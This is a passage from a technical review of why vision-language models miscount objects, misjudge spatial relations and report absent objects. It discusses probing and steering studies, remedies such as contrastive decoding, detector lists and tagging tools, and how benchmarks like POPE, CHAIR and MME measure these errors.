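The Thinking version scored higher than the direct answers at finding changes between images, so the large loss on that task came from poor reasoning rather than reasoning itself. It still scored 5.1 points higher than the direct answers on altered attributes but 2.9 points lower on counting.

Erased objects and altered attributes can both lead a model to give the usual answer. Reasoning raised accuracy on altered attributes, but its effect on erased objects ranged from a loss of 8.4 points for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to a gain of 14.5 for LLaVA-v1.6-7B. Errors caused by expectations may therefore need more than one remedy. Miscounting legs seems to belong with errors on altered attributes rather than errors in dense counting, since reasoning also helped the models that Alzahrani and colleagues tested on altered numbers of parts.

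### What the four tasks leave out

Zhou and colleagues chose a cause for each task before testing any models, so the four named causes are not findings. Models can make errors on a task for other reasons. For instance, the gap under a skateboard is small, and a model that reports wheels there may have seen it poorly.

The wording of the question also has a large effect. Some questions began by stating what is usual, such as that skateboards typically have four wheels. Accuracy was highest on these questions, at 69% for erased objects and 78% for altered attributes, although Zhou and colleagues had expected the opening statement to mislead the models. Other questions offered a choice between the usual answer and an absurd one, such as wheels or chicken wings. The model had to reject both, and accuracy was only 32% and 23%. Many errors on these two tasks may therefore come from accepting a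 false choice, much as LLaVA-1.5-7B accepted the logo on a cap that wasn't there. The counting questions don't require the model to reject a false choice.

Every question in the first task is about something missing, so a strong tendency to answer "no" would raise a model's score. Without matching questions about things that are present, we can't separate this tendency from the model's ability to tell whether something is there.

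Zhou and colleagues also had a language model read the written reasoning behind wrong answers and assign each one a more specific cause. For counting, it attributed 49% of errors to a faulty shortcut, such as assuming a regular pattern, 31% to losing track while listing objects and 20% to overlooking some of them. For altered attributes, it judged that in 13% of errors the vision-language model had noticed the unusual property and then explained it away. These percentages depend on which three causes the language model could choose from for each task and on how faithfully the written reasoning reflects the way the answer was reached.

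The benchmark has no task on spatial relations. Some edits move an object, but the model has to compare two images, which is different from judging whether a lamp is left of a laptop.

### Counting colours and counting blocks

Reasoning can also have opposite effects on two kinds of counting. Twelve open models were tested on pictures of objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each shown from two opposite sides. Switching reasoning on raised their accuracy at counting the different colours by an average of 13.9 points, but lowered their accuracy at counting the blocks from 29% to 20%.

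A model can count colours by writing a list and checking it for repeats. To count the blocks, it has to work out which ones appear in both views and which are hidden in one of them, and a written list isn't enough to work that out. So the contrast in *ReactBench* may depend more on whether the model can put the necessary steps into words than on whether the question asks for a number.

The hardest task was to give the number of blocks of each colour. Thirty people answered one question each, and 93% of them got every number right. The best of 16 models, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 7%. The test is strict because every number must be correct, but the individual numbers were often wrong too. When they answered directly, the open models gave the right number for only a third of the colours in an object, and they overcounted about 3.6 times as often as they undercounted. They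 may have counted some blocks twice, once in each view.

To test whether counting itself was the problem, the researchers showed Qwen3.5-27B the same blocks as separate flat tiles. Its accuracy was 3% on the three-dimensional objects and 52% on the tiles. Treating gold and yellow as the same colour raised these figures to 6% and 90%. Most of the wrong counts therefore came from the three-dimensional presentation. They are counting errors, but the model may have made them because it failed to relate positions across two views.

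The best of these models did better than people on some other geometric judgments, so a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for models. The best model was right 92% of the time about whether an object would fit in a container, compared with 73% for people. On whether an object had a column above a given height, the best model scored 90% and people 63%, although always giving the more common answer would have scored 77%. Each human figure comes from only 30 answers, but the models' lead is too large to put down to chance.

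Learning to count the colours did not fully carry over to a closely related question. Training only the language model of Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples raised its accuracy on the full set of colour counts from 3% to 69%, so the encoder must already have supplied much of the necessary information. The researchers then asked the model which colours were most common, which can be worked out from correct counts. It was right 35% of the time when it answered from the images and 74% of the time when it received its own counts as text.

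### Recognition and simpler judgments

Earlier models could often name objects while failing at much simpler visual judgments. In late 2024, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro took 51 visual tests, 29 of them from sets that clinicians use to assess patients. They named ordinary drawings of objects about as well as people or better, but did much worse at comparing line lengths or circle sizes and at making out overlapping shapes.

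Clinicians often treat a score more than two standard deviations below the average for healthy people as a significant deficit. By this standard, each model had deficits on 16 to 18 of the 50 tests with suitable human data. However, on tests that healthy people find very easy, even a small shortfall can count as a deficit. For example, a model that scores 93% has a deficit if people average 98% with a standard deviation of 2 points, but a model that scores 60% doesn't if people average 75% with a standard deviation of 10 points.

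This profile shows that a model can recognize objects while misjudging their size or orientation. It is a single dissociation, because no model showed the reverse. The three models' scores correlated above 0.79 across the tests, so their failures were largely the same. These failures could have one cause that affects fine visual comparisons more than naming, or several causes that all three models share.

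In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) had nine models released between 2017 and 2025 describe 200 images. Half were everyday photographs and half were film scenes with complex social behaviour. The older models often overlooked objects, misnamed them, left out important ones they had recognized, or described objects that weren't there. All four kinds of error were rare in the recent models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.

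One remaining difference was that the recent models sometimes relied on different parts of the image than people did. Murlidaran and Eckstein measured this by covering a third of an image at a time and checking how much the descriptions changed. They call this a spatial dependence error, but it doesn't mean that the model misjudged where anything was. A model can make this error and still describe the image correctly.

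The joint decline doesn't show that the errors had a common cause, because the models changed in almost every respect between 2017 and 2025. The instructions probably also kept some errors low, because they limited the recent models to a single sentence and excluded objects that didn't help explain the scene. A model that mentions three objects has few chances to invent one, and it rarely needs to give a number or an exact position. These results are therefore compatible with the much higher error rates in *ReactBench*.

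### Where information about number and position is lost

Testing a model at several stages can show whether two kinds of error arise at the same stage. In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the output of the encoder and of the projector, then compared the probes' results with the model's own answers. The images were computer-generated and showed either one to four objects to count or two objects in one of four spatial relations. Guessing would score 25% on both tasks.

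| Model and task | Probe after encoder | Probe after projector | Model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, counting | 93% | 94% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, counting | 93% | 94% | 74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, counting | 94% | 96% | 81% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, relations | 50% | 51% | 63% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, relations | 51% | 49% | 74% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, relations | 50% | 50% | 38% |

Chandhok and colleagues conclude that the language model loses information about number, whereas the encoder never captures enough about spatial relations. They suggest that the encoder's training data are partly responsible for its weakness, because only about 0.2% of the examples described spatial relations. If they are right, counting and spatial errors arise at different stages.

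The results for LLaVA-1.5 contradict the second half of this conclusion. The language model receives all its information about the image from the encoder, through the projector. Its answers were right 74% of the time and the probe's only 51%, so the encoder must have supplied information that the probe missed. The language model couldn't have guessed the relations from the question, since a similar model without the image scored 26%. The probe probably did badly because it used the average of all the visual tokens, which discards much of the information about where each token came from. An average can still reflect how many objects there are, or at least how much of the image they cover.

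The models' own answers provide better evidence of separate causes. The 13B version of LLaVA-1.5 was less accurate than the 7B version on counting (74% versus 81%) but more accurate on relations (74% versus 63%). The probes after the encoder barely differed, so the change probably came from the language model. A general increase in ability can't explain why one score fell and the other rose. *ReactBench* can't provide this kind of reversal for spatial relations. However, the LLaVA-1.5 result comes from a single pair of old models and could partly reflect a preference for certain answers.

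### Switching off heads by function

A more direct test is to switch off parts of the language model. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, broke 1,409 questions about images into 5,744 smaller ones and labelled each smaller question with one of eight functions, such as low-level vision, high-level vision or mathematical reasoning. For each function, they trained a probe on every attention head to tell that function's questions from the rest, and selected the 10% of heads with the most accurate probes.

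Suppressing the selected heads usually hurt performance much more than suppressing the same number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy on low-level vision questions was 30% with the selected heads suppressed and 83% with random heads suppressed. The difference was smaller for high-level vision (73% and 85%). Jiang and colleagues also report that suppressing the heads for one function generally hurt that function more than suppressing the heads for another did, as we would expect if the functions used separate machinery.

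In the same model, 18% of the selected heads served more than one function, which is less overlap than expected by chance. If each of the eight functions had a random tenth of the heads, a given head would have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of serving at least one function and a 19% chance of serving two or more, so about a third of the selected heads would be shared. But the method tends to select heads whose output differs between kinds of question, and may miss those that do the same work for all of them.

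The eight functions also don't match the three kinds of error one to one. Counting belongs to mathematical reasoning, but number is also among the low-level visual features, along with colour and position. High-level vision includes both recognizing objects and judging how they are arranged. Heads selected for high-level vision could therefore cause spatial errors, object errors or both, and the published scores don't separate them. The experiment on bounding boxes and spatial relations is more informative here. Switching off the heads for one task also harmed the other.

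Results on other benchmarks varied between models. On Clevr-Math, which asks about adding and removing simple shapes, suppressing the mathematical heads lowered accuracy from 93% to 13% in InternVL3-8B and from 70% to 59% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but raised it from 20% to 29% in InternVL3-2B. Some failures were too general to reveal a specific function. One model with suppressed heads, for example, repeated the placeholder "Your answer here" from its instructions.

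Another example from Clevr-Math looks more like a specific failure of counting. The picture showed three purple cylinders, and the model had to work out how many there would be after adding six more. The intact model listed the three cylinders and answered nine. After Jiang and colleagues suppressed the mathematical heads, the model again listed three cylinders, but gave their total as two and answered eight.

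## Whether a remedy for one kind of error helps the others

Testing a remedy on several kinds of error can help show whether they share a cause, because removing a shared cause should reduce all of them. However, some remedies leave the model's own fault in place and get the answer another way, for example from a separate program that counts objects. Testing these remedies reveals little about what other errors the fault causes. Other remedies only make the model answer "yes" less often, which reduces wrong "yes" answers of every kind without helping the model use the image.

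### Contrasting the image with a distorted copy

Leng and colleagues introduced visual contrastive decoding in 2023 to reduce object errors. The idea is that if a model would give the same answer without a clear view of the image, the answer probably comes from expectation. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the probability of each possible next word from the image and the question.
2. Add random noise to the image and compute the probabilities again.
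3. Combine the two results so that words lose score if the distorted image supports them.
4. Discard any word that was very improbable with the clear image, and choose among the rest.

The score of a word w in the third step is

score(w) = (1 + α) log p(w | clear image) − α log p(w | distorted image)

where α sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose that a model gives "yes, there is a mouse" a probability of 55% with the clear image and 70% with the distorted one. With α = 1, the probability of "yes" falls to 39%, so the model's preferred answer becomes "no".

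For yes/no questions, this amounts to moving the criterion. Let L be the log odds of "yes" with the clear image and L₀ the log odds with the distorted one. The contrast favours "yes" only when

L > αL₀ / (1 + α)

In the example, L is 0.20 and the threshold rises from 0 to 0.42. If L₀ is about the same for every object, the method shifts the criterion equally for each and leaves sensitivity unchanged. The method can correct errors caused by expectation only if L₀ is higher for objects that usually belong in the scene.

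*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes much of the improvement from such methods to a change in how often the models answer yes or no. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide data for a similar check in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* They tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE and on MMHal-Bench, where an AI judge scores free answers from 0 to 6. The table uses the set of POPE questions in which the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects shown. We can calculate false-alarm rates and sensitivity (d′) from the published accuracy and hit rates.

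| Method | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Counting score | Relation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 73% | 18% | 1.53 | 1.42 | 1.92 |
| Contrast with a distorted image | 74% | 19% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Beam search | 76% | 9% | 2.06 | 1.83 | 2.17 |
| Contrast with no image (SAFE) | 82% | 17% | 1.88 | 3.08 | 4.25 |

Contrastive decoding with a distorted image hardly changed sensitivity to objects, and the counting and relation scores fell slightly. Beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and prefers the most probable, did much better on objects without any contrast. Some of the benefit others have credited to contrastive decoding may therefore come from its last step, which also excludes improbable words.

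SAFE, Zhao's own method, replaces the distorted image with no visual information and penalizes words whose probability hardly depends on the image. Compared with beam search, it raised the counting and relation scores substantially but lowered sensitivity to objects. Taken at face value, this suggests that counting and relation errors share a cause, which is that the model relies more on text than on the image.

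But each of these two scores comes from about 12 questions graded by a single AI judge. All eight categories in the benchmark improved, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour SAFE's cautious answers. SAFE's measure of reliance on the image is also weak. It ranked a correct object word above a hallucinated one only 59% of the time, when chance is 50%.

### Making the model attend more to the image

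If models miscount because they neglect the image, increasing their attention to it should help. Le, Irawan and Vo (2026), in *Counting to Four is still a Chore for VLMs*, found that models devoted only about 11% of their attention to visual tokens. They also trained small object detectors on the internal states of several models. The detectors worked better on the projector's output than on states inside the language model, where information about each object seemed to fade.

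They then fine-tuned three models to count, with a penalty for neglecting the image:

penalty = max(0, 0.4 − s)

Here s is the share of attention that goes to visual tokens. The penalty is 0.29 when s is 0.11 and disappears once s reaches 0.4. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning that includes the penalty:

| Model | Drawn circles | Photographs, validation set | Photographs, test set |
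|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 84.9% → 85.2% | 17.5% → 17.7% | 16.6% → 16.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 18.2% → 30.4% | 20.3% → 18.2% | 14.0% → 13.4% |
| InternVL3.5 | 63.1% → 53.7% | 16.9% → 17.7% | 14.4% → 14.9% |

On photographs, no gain exceeded one point. Results on circles varied widely, with both gains and losses. Fine-tuning can improve one counting task while making another worse. Without the penalty, it raised Qwen3-VL's accuracy on the validation set's photographs from 8% to 20% but lowered its accuracy on circles from 48% to 18%.

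Changing attention without retraining has not worked much better. In *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025) doubled the attention to visual tokens, then rescaled all attention to total 100%, so a visual share of 11% would become about 20%. When they did this in every layer, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on synthetic images fell from 33% to 7%.

Their best intervention on this model used a separate program to find the objects, then doubled attention to them and halved attention to the background, only in the late layers. Accuracy rose from 33% to 35% on synthetic images and from 22% to 26% on photographs. The same change lowered Kimi-VL's accuracy by about 2 points on both kinds of image.

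Insufficient attention is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of these counting errors. More attention to the right patches doesn't help much if the model still fails to separate the objects or add them up. Neither experiment tested spatial relations or whether objects were present, so the experiments don't show whether the interventions affect those errors too.

### Giving the model a list of objects

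An object detector can do some of the identifying, counting and locating for the model. *GroundCount* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) ran the YOLOv13x detector on each image and gave the model both the image and the detector's results, which were added to the prompt. Each line of the results named and numbered an object and gave its rough position and the detector's confidence, as in "bowl 2 middle-left: 0.82".

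This raised the accuracy of four models on yes/no questions about number by 6.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Ovis2.5-2B improved from 74.7% to 81.3%, while the detector alone would have scored 72.8%. The image and the list each seem to have provided information the other lacked. The fifth model, InternVL3.5-1B, became slightly less accurate.

The positions in the list contributed little. Removing them lowered the scores of the two strongest models by 0.6 and 1.8 points and raised the scores of the other three. The models thus benefited mainly from having the objects listed one by one.

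False detections did much more damage. When Chen and colleagues made the detector less strict, so that it listed more objects that weren't there, the accuracy of Molmo2-4B fell by 16.9 points, to about 9 points below its accuracy without any list. Invented objects can evidently cause wrong counts even when they come from another program.

Models also count objects that aren't in the image. *AROMA* (Zhang, 2026) steers a model's count by intervening inside the model, and most of the errors it selected for correction were positive counts of absent objects. These are object errors expressed as numbers, so a remedy for fabricated objects should prevent them.

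Chen and colleagues tested the list only on counting questions. It could also help with their benchmark's questions about objects and positions, but an improvement there would come from the detector's information and would not show that the errors share a cause in the model.

### Letting the model mark what it counts

Children often count by touching each object or moving it aside. *Give the Model a Finger* (Jia, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models tools for doing something similar. A model could place a numbered tag at chosen coordinates, see the tagged image, and then add more tags or answer. Other tools enlarged part of the image, greyed out objects or added a grid. None of the tools could detect objects, so the model still had to find them itself.

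With these tools, one model that had previously guessed could count fifty dots exactly, but most of the others were no better or worse. The table shows some of the results with the tagging tool alone. The pointing error is the typical distance between a tag and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

| Model | Dots, without → with tags | Photographs of 2 to 10 objects, without → with tags | Pointing error |
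|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36% → 50% | 71% → 71% | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% → 36% | 66% → 79% | 8.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% → 94% | 89% → 87% | 1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% → 62% | 74% → 82% | 33.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 48% → 18% | 67% → 66% | 40.4 |

Of the nine models, only Flash-Lite counted dots more accurately with tags. When it could also enlarge parts of the image, the largest number it could reliably count rose from 7 to 20. On photographs with few objects, only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain was statistically reliable. On photographs of 8 to 80 objects, tagging did not reliably help any model.

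The tags show how each count went wrong. GPT-5 mini often placed tags far from any object, which made its count less accurate. Models that placed tags precisely erred mostly by missing objects in crowded photographs, and seldom counted an object twice. Jia and colleagues also removed a correct tag without telling the models. Gemini 3.7 Flash put it back in 84% of trials, so it was keeping track of which objects it had tagged.

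Counting with tags therefore requires a model to locate objects precisely, which it may not need to do when it answers directly. A model that points badly can then miscount for a new reason. The remedy creates this link between counting and location, so the link doesn't show that trouble locating objects caused the original miscounts.

Seeing the tags may not matter much either. When five models listed the objects' coordinates without seeing any marks, they were at least as accurate as with tagging in 11 of 15 comparisons. In Chen's experiment, Molmo2-4B improved from 67.4% to 71.1% using its own pointing mode, about half the gain it got from the detector's list.

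Jia and colleagues measured only counting. Haputhanthri and colleagues found that training in pointing improved both counting and visual search, but they did not test whether it reduced spatial errors or false reports of objects.

### Supplying evidence about relations

Patil, Saxena and Andreopoulos (2026), in *RelCheck*, come closest to testing one remedy on all three kinds of error. They started with a method modelled on an earlier one called Woodpecker, in which a detector and another vision-language model check the objects and attributes in an answer. A language model then corrects the answer. RelCheck adds two sources of evidence about relations. One is a program that recognizes relations such as "cat wearing hat", and the other is a geometric rule for the boxes around objects. For example, the rule treats object i as being to the left of object j when

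xᵢ < xⱼ − 0.08

where x is the horizontal centre of a box, as a fraction of the image's width. The margin of 0.08 prevents a judgment about objects that are nearly aligned.

The method was tested on answers from LLaVA v1 13B, a 2023 model. The benchmark has two questions for each image, one whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no. The score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200.

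| Evidence for the correction | Existence | Count | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130.0 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| Objects and attributes | 185.0 | 146.7 | 103.3 |
| Objects, attributes and relations | 195.0 | 146.7 | 135.0 |

Evidence about objects and attributes improved all three scores, as we would expect if the errors had a common cause. One such cause, visible in the uncorrected answers, is giving the same answer whatever the image shows. Before correction, LLaVA v1 answered half of the position questions correctly but never both questions about the same image, so it must have given the same answer to both every time.

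On POPE, the same model answered "yes" for 98% of objects that were present and 74% of absent objects that often appear with them. After the correction without relations, these rates fell to 79% and 18%. The criterion, which measures bias towards one answer, moved from −1.37 to 0.04, while d′, which measures how well the model distinguishes present from absent objects, rose only from 1.46 to 1.71. A strong bias towards "yes" can therefore cause all three kinds of error in yes/no tests, although the correction also supplied information about number and position.

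Adding evidence about relations raised the position score by another 32 points and left counting unchanged. This fits separate causes, but neither of the added sources contains a number, so they couldn't have improved the count even if the model's own counting and spatial errors shared a cause.

The 10-point gain on existence comes from only two more correct answers out of 60. Small changes in these scores are also hard to trust, because adding the geometric rule alone raised the existence and colour scores by about 22 points in total, although the rule supplied evidence for only 5 of those 120 questions.

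### Supplying a three-dimensional layout

The boxes in RelCheck are flat, so they can't show whether one object is behind another. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Geo3R*, use separate programs to estimate how far each object is from the camera, which way it faces and how the camera is tilted. To recover an object's width, for instance, they need its width in pixels, its distance z and the camera's focal length f, also in pixels:

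width = pixels × z / f

If f is 1,000, an object 200 pixels wide and 2 metres away is 0.4 metres wide. An object 100 pixels wide and 6 metres away is 0.6 metres wide, so it is larger even though it looks smaller. The method describes the resulting layout in text, including where each object is from the point of view of the others, and adds the description to the prompt.

Across 18 spatial tasks, average accuracy rose from 43.2% to 46.1% for LLaVA-1.5, from 55.1% to 66.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 65.3% to 72.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Removing the image at the final step lowered each model's accuracy by only about 1.5 points, so most of the information they needed was in the text. The gains show that the models had lacked a usable layout. Similarly, Dan's models answered nearly every question correctly when given positions on the floor. The gains don't show that the models became better at working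 out the layout from an image.

Wang and colleagues also tried four existing remedies for hallucination on LLaVA-1.5, and each changed its spatial average by less than one point. One of them, OPERA, mainly targets object errors, but its result is only weak evidence that object and spatial errors have different causes. The model was already close to the guessing level of 41.7%, and OPERA did little for its object errors in Zhao's tests. Compared with beam search, it raised both hits and false alarms on questions about random absent objects. Because OPERA barely helped with object errors, its result can't show whether a remedy that did help would also reduce spatial errors. None of Wang's 18 tasks involved counting or asked whether an object was present.

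### Strengthening the signal for direction

Changing a model's own components is a better test of causes because no outside program supplies the answer. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) used activation patching on pairs of images showing the same two objects in opposite positions to find the attention heads that determine answers about direction. Disabling about 1% or fewer of the language model's heads typically removed over 90% of its preference for the correct direction.

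They then strengthened the signal in these heads. Let h be a head's output, μ its average output, and v the direction that distinguishes "left" from "right" in that output. The new output is

h + α[(h − μ) · v]v

The dot product measures how strongly the head's output points towards one of the answers. With α = 2.75, a dot product of 0.2 becomes 0.75 and one of −0.2 becomes −0.75. The method strengthens whichever answer the output already points towards, using no information about which is correct.

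The table shows the average effect on accuracy for directions and on F1 for POPE. The F1 score falls when a model fabricates or omits more objects.

| Model | Heads steered | Directions | Objects (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 | +7.9 points | −0.2 points |
| Ministral3-3B | 7 | +6.5 points | −0.9 points |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | +1.4 points | −0.4 points |

Steering the same number of randomly chosen heads did not produce these gains. A weak signal in a few heads therefore seems to cause some spatial errors without causing object errors. Both kinds of error could still share an earlier fault that steering these heads would not repair, such as an encoder that loses detail.

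Stöhr and colleagues also tested two methods that change how widely the model's attention spreads over the image. One of them, ScalingVis, raised Gemma's accuracy on directions by an average of 4.1 points but lowered its F1 on POPE by 3.3 points. If the method had weakened a fault common to both, we would expect both scores to rise. But ScalingVis changes every head in the language model, so it may have lowered the POPE score by disturbing the processing that object questions require.

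The experiment gives no separate result for counting. One of its general tests, VQAv2, includes questions about number, but an average over all questions would hide any effect on those.

In Ministral, six of the ten most important attention heads were the same for left/right, above/below and in front/behind, which suggests that different spatial errors can share a cause late in the model. Left/right and up/down answers depend on different position codes in the encoders that Cui, Yang and colleagues studied, but both may depend on some of the same heads later.

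### Training that improves reasoning and harms perception

Training a model to reason can make other errors more common. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models trained to reason at length against the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built from. The reasoning models did worse on five sets of questions that mainly test perception. Training by trial and error alone (reinforcement learning) harmed perception less than first training the model on written examples of reasoning.

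The reasoning models paid less attention to the image, and even less as they wrote more. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models increasingly relied on their own text. In one example, a model described four people as three and reasoned from the wrong number. But reduced attention may be a symptom rather than the cause, since directly increasing it has done little for counting.

As Liu and colleagues lengthened the models' reasoning, accuracy usually rose and then fell, and the best length was shorter for perception than for mathematics. They didn't separate counting, spatial and object errors, so their results can't show whether the training harms all three. In *ReactBench*, step-by-step reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others, which suggests that the training may not harm all three.

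### Larger models and more training data

Whether these errors have separate causes may matter little if larger models and more data reduce all of them, and there is some evidence that they improve together. Ocean-R1, one of the models in Liu's comparison, comes in two sizes trained on the same amounts of reasoning and perception data. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 62% on perception and 52% on reasoning, compared with 53% and 46% for the 3-billion-parameter version.

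Enlarging a model can improve its encoder and attention heads and increase its exposure to large numbers at once, so separate faults may shrink together.

The improvement is also uneven. Molmo2-4B recognized objects best of Chen's five models, at 90%, but ranked only fourth at counting, at 67%. Ovis2.5-2B, with half as many parameters, scored 89% on objects and 75% on counting. On Le's drawn shapes, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly 36% of the time and the much larger Llama-3.2-11B only 24%. Liu and colleagues likewise found that, for balancing reasoning and perception, the kind of training data mattered more than the amount.

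The strongest models still make many counting errors in difficult scenes. In Jia's tests, Gemini 3.7 Flash reliably counted up to about 150 dots but gave the exact number for only 52% of photographs with 8 to 80 objects. Later models may do better on both, and a developer with enough money may not need to know why. But someone who has to correct an existing model still needs to know the cause to decide which remedy is worth trying.

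### Choosing a remedy by cause

The table pairs each suspected cause with a remedy. "Tested" means researchers measured the remedy's effect on that kind of error. In most cases they did not first confirm that the listed cause produced the errors, so the pairings are less certain than the measured effects.

| Suspected cause | Remedy | Tested on its target? | Effect on other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
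| A lean towards "yes" | Train the model to be more cautious, or correct its answers with a detector | Tested: fewer fabrications, more omissions | Tested for correction only: counting and position also improved in one old model |
| Expectation outweighs the image | Contrast the answer with one from a distorted image or no image | Tested: no clear gain in sensitivity to objects | Tested: SAFE raised counting and relation scores in one small test |
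| The model copies a number from the prompt | Switch off the copying heads | Tested: copying fell to 10% or less | Tested on colour: the model followed wrong colours less often |
| The total is available but the output is wrong | Retrain the output layer | Tested: large gain on shapes, small gain on photographs | Not measured |
| The model misses objects or counts them twice | Add a detector's list | Tested: four of five models improved | Not measured |
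| The model loses its place while counting | Have it point to or tag each object | Tested: tags helped few models, and poor pointers did worse | Tested for pointing only: visual search improved |
| The signal for direction is weak | Strengthen the heads that carry it | Tested: gains of 1.4 to 7.9 points | Tested on objects: slightly worse; counting not measured separately |
| The model mistakes the flat picture for the layout of the scene | Add estimated distances and orientations | Tested: gains of 2.9 to 10.9 points | Not measured |
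| The model mixes up objects' features | Draw numbered rows on the image | Tested: fewer description errors in three of four models | Tested: counting and relations improved in some models |
| The encoder loses small details | Enlarge the relevant part of the image | Not tested on errors traced to the encoder | Not measured |

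## How to design a test that identifies the cause

The usual tests of hallucination cover one kind of error or merge several into a single score. To identify a cause, a test has to measure counting, spatial and object errors in the same scenes while changing one thing at a time.

### What the standard tests count

CHAIR scores descriptions that a model writes freely. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined it as

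CHAIR = absent objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

A program picks out the objects in the description and checks them against labels and captions that people wrote for the image. It recognizes 80 kinds of object and turns every word into the singular, so "four dogs" and "five dogs" both become "dog". Wrong counts, wrong positions and omissions therefore can't affect the score.

The length of a description can affect the rate of object errors. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked an early LLaVA model for "a short caption" and then for "a brief description". The second request produced longer answers, and the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

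Li and colleagues proposed POPE as a more stable test. It asks yes/no questions about 500 photographs, six for each, and half of the questions are about absent objects. The absent objects are random ones, ones that are common in the whole dataset, or ones that often accompany what is shown. The main score is F1, which combines precision P (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall R (the share of present objects that get a "yes"):

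F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

When half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 67%. In one version of the test, LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time and got an F1 of 66%, higher than MiniGPT-4's 63%. But MiniGPT-4 was right 62% of the time, while LLaVA was right 50% of the time, which is chance.

Even a perfect POPE score gives no information about counting, because a model can tell that there is a dog without separating one dog from another. Li and colleagues explicitly left number and position to later work.

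Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MME*, did include them. Their benchmark has separate yes/no tests of existence, number, position and colour, each with 30 images and two questions per image, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". These are the results for three of the 30 models they tested:

| Model | Existence | Number | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | 98% | 58% | 60% |
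| Muffin | 98% | 87% | 53% |
| Lion | 97% | 85% | 83% |

The existence test didn't distinguish these models, although they differed greatly in counting and in judging position. But with only 60 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so Otter and Muffin may be equally good at judging position. The format also doesn't measure the size of a miscount, because a model that wrongly accepts "four" loses the same credit whether there are five objects or twelve.

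All three tests are still in use. *Beyond Logits* (2026) evaluates a remedy for hallucination on POPE and MME, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR.

### What newer tests add

*Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, or MIOH, makes the same kinds of question harder in three ways. It adds more photographs, uses small or partly hidden objects, or shows a misleading context, such as a kitchen without the frying pan one would expect. The table gives average accuracy across 29 models:

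| Task | Easy | Misleading context | Small or hidden objects | More photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 62% | 52% | 52% | 30% |
| Counting | 24% | 30% | 27% | 21% |
| Position | 47% | 35% | 45% | 22% |

Misleading context lowered accuracy on existence and position but not on counting. MIOH attributes this apparent dissociation to a floor effect: most models were already close to guessing on the easy counting questions, so their scores had little room to fall.

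That explanation doesn't fit the strongest models. GPT-5's accuracy on counting barely changed, from 55% on easy questions to 54% with misleading context, while its accuracy on position fell from 89% to 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern. Expectation may affect position more than counting, but the position questions used photographs from a different dataset, and a context that suggests a frying pan doesn't suggest how many there are. A fairer comparison would ask both questions about the same scenes, with context that creates an expectation about both number and position.

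Another approach is to sort the errors in free descriptions by type. For *ZINA*, Wada, Matsuda and colleagues (2025) had 211 people mark the wrong words in about 6,900 descriptions by twelve models and label each error. For GPT-4o, 30% of the errors concerned objects, 10% numbers and 8% relations. These are shares of all errors, not error rates, so the share for numbers may be low because the descriptions contain few numbers. Each share also depends on the other errors, so a remedy that halved GPT-4o's object errors and changed nothing else would raise the share of number errors from 10.0% to 11.8%.

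One error can also lead to others. Wada and colleagues give the example of a model that mentions apples when there are none and then describes where they are. An annotator could record both an object error and a relation error, although the model may have had no trouble with position.

For counting, *UNICBench* (Rong, Han and colleagues) asks for a number and records how far off it is. On its 5,508 image questions, GPT-5 gave the exact number 17% of the time and came within 20% of it 48% of the time. Across models, the typical error was often an undercount. The average error is less informative because a few very large answers can dominate it. InternVL3.5-1B was off by an average of 4.5 when there were up to ten objects, but by 16,687 over the whole set.

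Refusals can make a model's average error misleadingly low. On questions about audio, GPT-Audio-mini had an average error of 0.6, but it gave a number for only 63% of the clips. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B answered every question, including those with very large counts, and had an average error of 29.

Rong and colleagues also test counting in text. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact number for 63% of the text questions and 20% of the image questions. We can't attribute the whole gap to vision, because half of the text questions have answers of four or less, while many of the images show crowds.

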